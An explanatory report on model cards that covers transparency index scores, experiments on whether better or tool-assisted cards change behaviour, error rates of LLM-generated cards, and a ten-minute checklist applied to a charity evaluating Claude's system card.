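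The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but much of the drop since then may come from changes to the index itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original questions, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that the researchers made several of them harder to satisfy. The set of companies also changed. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, while in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information for six companies.

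Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the three highest scorers.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to other businesses. This fits what the interviewed developers said about product adoption, because a corporate customer can refuse to buy until it gets an answer. But three companies are too few to prove this, and Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored higher when they put more effort into preparing their own reports.

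A high score doesn't mean that a company reports results by group. This is also true of the automated scoring system that Mamirov and colleagues propose, in which fairness and bias tests are worth 3 points out of 100, so a developer could leave them out and still score 97.

The index's latest edition is from December 2025. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) has since applied 24 of its questions to 41 model releases, covering only what developers disclose about the first and largest stage of training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on standard tests of fairness, safety and similar qualities.

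The exceptions tend to concern groups that a company has a particular reason to worry about. For example, OpenAI reports separate safety results for users under 18, which are valuable to a parent or a school. But those results cover harmful answers, and a model could avoid all of those and still explain fractions badly to a child who is learning English.

### Whether a better card changes what people do

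Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on what model cards achieve. They chose 42 fairly popular models on Hugging Face that had either no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card of roughly 600 words for each model, spending about 40 minutes per card. The team added 26 of the cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

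Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 48%, while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for their comparison models.

Liang and colleagues offer a weak explanation, that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect on the 26 models. The holiday fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and it would also have reduced downloads of the comparison models. With so few models, a burst of interest in two or three of them could account for much of the 29%. The experiment is consistent with either a moderate benefit or almost none.

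Downloads are also a poor measure of what Mitchell and colleagues hoped for, because a good card should sometimes put people off. If a clinic reads that a model misses many cases in older women and chooses another model, the card has worked even though downloads have fallen. A 600-word card may also attract users because it includes instructions for running the model, regardless of what it contains about fairness. A better experiment would give people a task and several models, vary the cards, and count how often they choose a model that is unsuitable for the people in the task.

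There is even less evidence about readers. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found interactive cards help people understand how a model behaves. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asks survey participants to imagine choosing a model for a chatbot and to rank statements of the model's limits and comparisons of its fairness against features such as cited sources. These rankings show what people value, but someone who ranks fairness results first may still not notice that a card has none.

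A card can be useful even if few people read it, as with the health-software cards that clinicians rarely opened but hospital purchasing teams used.

Long cards are harder to read. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns 28 cards for leading models into trading cards for the general public, puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. That takes about two hours to read at a normal speed, compared with a few minutes for the one or two pages proposed in 2019. The site's trading card for the model leads with scores for reasoning and advanced mathematics, which suit a game but don't show which people the model works poorly for.

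Experts also skip parts of these cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's newest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) concentrates on what is new, having reviewed many earlier cards. This suits regular readers, but a first-time buyer also needs to know about old weaknesses the company never fixed.

Gender Shades is still the clearest case in which results by group changed a product, but outsiders published those results. A developer's own card might have the same effect if it reported an equally embarrassing gap.

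### Prompting authors to write more

Hugging Face labels every model's description "Model Card" and offers guidance on writing one. Bhat and colleagues found that these descriptions were no more complete than ordinary ones on the code-sharing site GitHub that never used the term. They suspected that the label and guidance achieved little because they come after the model is finished, when the author wants to move on.

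They therefore built DocML, a tool that shows the sections of a model card beside the author's code. It explains each section when the author points at its title, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections before the author exports the card. To test it, they asked 16 people who had built models to improve a poor card and then update it for a new model. Only eight of them had the tool.

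Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, and nobody in the other group of eight did. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity. The third also discussed how it might affect two particular groups. This is promising but could easily be luck. If three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would be assigned to the same group by chance about one time in five.

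DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three mistakes in the original card, so each group of eight people had 24 chances to correct a mistake. The group with DocML made nine corrections and the group without it made ten. People without the tool also tended to add more new sections, mostly about performance.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a bad place to test reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. Participants also knew that researchers were watching. Outside the laboratory, an author with a deadline may close the panel. Even an author who is reminded to mention race may not have test data labelled by race. A stronger prompt would be a company rule against releasing a model until the table of results by group is complete or someone has signed an explanation of why it is not.

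### Cards written by language models

A language model can write a card in minutes if a model's developers won't. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested two programs on the 48 cards described above. MCTidy rearranges an existing card into the standard sections, and MCGenie writes a new card from the model's files and any research paper about it.

People had to correct something in 147 of the 1,440 rearranged sections (10.2%). Most of the additions they corrected were vague guesses about intended users or ethical considerations that the developer had never written. Technical errors were rare. But a reader may take an invented list of intended users as the developer's own statement of who can safely use the model.

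Of the 48 cards that MCGenie wrote, 26 had no factual errors. The other 22 had one to three incorrect sections each, about 31 in total, or around 2% of all sections. Two language models checked each section against the files the card cited, and a third settled disagreements. Because the researchers didn't check these verdicts by hand, the real error rate may be higher or lower.

About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were unsupported claims, and the rest involved sources that the judges could not find or confirm. Some errors came from the developer's own documents. For example, the paper and the settings file for the speech recogniser Whisper gave different figures for how the model processes sound, and MCGenie copied the one from the paper. A person could have made the same mistake, and a program that flagged the conflict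 would be more useful than one that chose one of the figures.

For 28 cards, MCGenie found information on how developers had prepared their test data, which only 12 of the originals included. But the section on intersectional results was still empty in 41 cards, compared with 44 of the originals. In nearly every case, this was probably because nobody had tested the model on combined groups.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the same limit with a much larger collection of 2,541 models and datasets. When three language models independently drafted the ethics section of a card, their drafts were very similar, mainly because the sources contained almost no information on ethics. Their agreement was therefore not evidence of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also found that programs that complete more of a card tend to stick less closely to the evidence.

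A program can do the clerical work, such as collecting version numbers and moving scattered facts under the right headings. It can't decide what the developer intended the model for or which groups matter in a particular use, and it can't promise on the company's behalf to fix a fault. A sensible rule is to let the program leave a section blank, and to have a named person approve anything about users, exclusions or groups.

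Automation is more promising when a program measures something instead of describing it. In the 2022 survey, 85% of the sections on environmental impact came from tools that create models and automatically add a line about carbon emissions to the card. Someone would still have to collect the labels for a test set, but a tool could then calculate the error rates, counts and intervals for every combination of groups and add the table to the card.

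### Judging a card in ten minutes

Checking a card against the full list of items in "Writing up the evaluation so that a reader can check it" takes an hour or more, but a reader can decide in ten minutes whether the card is worth checking in full.

1. Compare the name, version and date on the card with the model on offer (one minute).
2. Write down what you want to use the model for and whom it will affect. Then look for a statement that covers this use or rules it out (two minutes).
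3. Search the text for the people you have written down, using several words for each group, and for any combination of them (three minutes). Searching works better than reading the headings, since Mamirov and colleagues found information about usage under 97 different titles in 100 cards.
4. Take the worst result for any of these groups. Check what the rate divides by and how many people or cases it rests on (two minutes).
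5. Find out who ran that test, and whether they tested the same product that you would be using (one minute).
6. List what is missing, and decide whether to reject the model, question the developer or run your own test (one minute).

Suppose a housing charity in Leeds wants Claude to draft replies to tenants, many of whom write in Polish or Urdu. Its manager finds Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026. The manager has only ten minutes to read it, so must rely mostly on the executive summary.

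On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version of both models, which has its own system card. If the charity would be using 5.2, the manager should use that card instead and treat the 5.1 results as background.

The summary describes Fable 5.1 as available for general use. Letters about damp and rent arrears shouldn't trigger its safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. None of this rules out the charity's plan, but being available for general use isn't evidence that the model understands English housing law or writes good Urdu.

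The summary mentions tests of bias together with tests of user wellbeing and of requests covered by Anthropic's usage policy. It describes the results as "mixed" compared with those for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. This doesn't show whether tenants who write in Urdu get worse replies than those who write in English, so the manager should spend the three minutes for searching on "Urdu", "Polish", "language" and "dialect" in the full card. If a search turns up a score, the manager should check whether it comes from a task like answering letters or from a multiple-choice exam, which would show little about the quality of a reply.

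Anthropic ran this set of safety tests on Mythos 5.1, but the charity would get Fable 5.1. The two differ only in their safeguards, so most results should carry over. They might not for an organisation whose questions come close to the blocked subjects, such as a clinic that advises patients about infections. The summary also mentions outside testing by METR, an AI safety research group, but in connection with the risk from automated AI research, so it isn't independent confirmation of the bias results.

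The summary gives the charity no reason to reject the model, but too little evidence to justify sending the model's drafts to tenants unchecked. The manager could ask Anthropic for results in Polish and Urdu, but a small customer may not get an answer. The charity would learn more by running its own test, since no developer's card is likely to cover its own tenants. It could take 100 old letters in each of the three languages, have the model draft replies, and ask advisers who speak the language to mark each draft as fit to send or not. If 85 of the 100 English drafts pass and only 65 of the Urdu ones do, the gap is too large to attribute to chance, and an adviser should check every Urdu reply. If the figures are 85 and 80, the test is too small to show whether there is a real difference.
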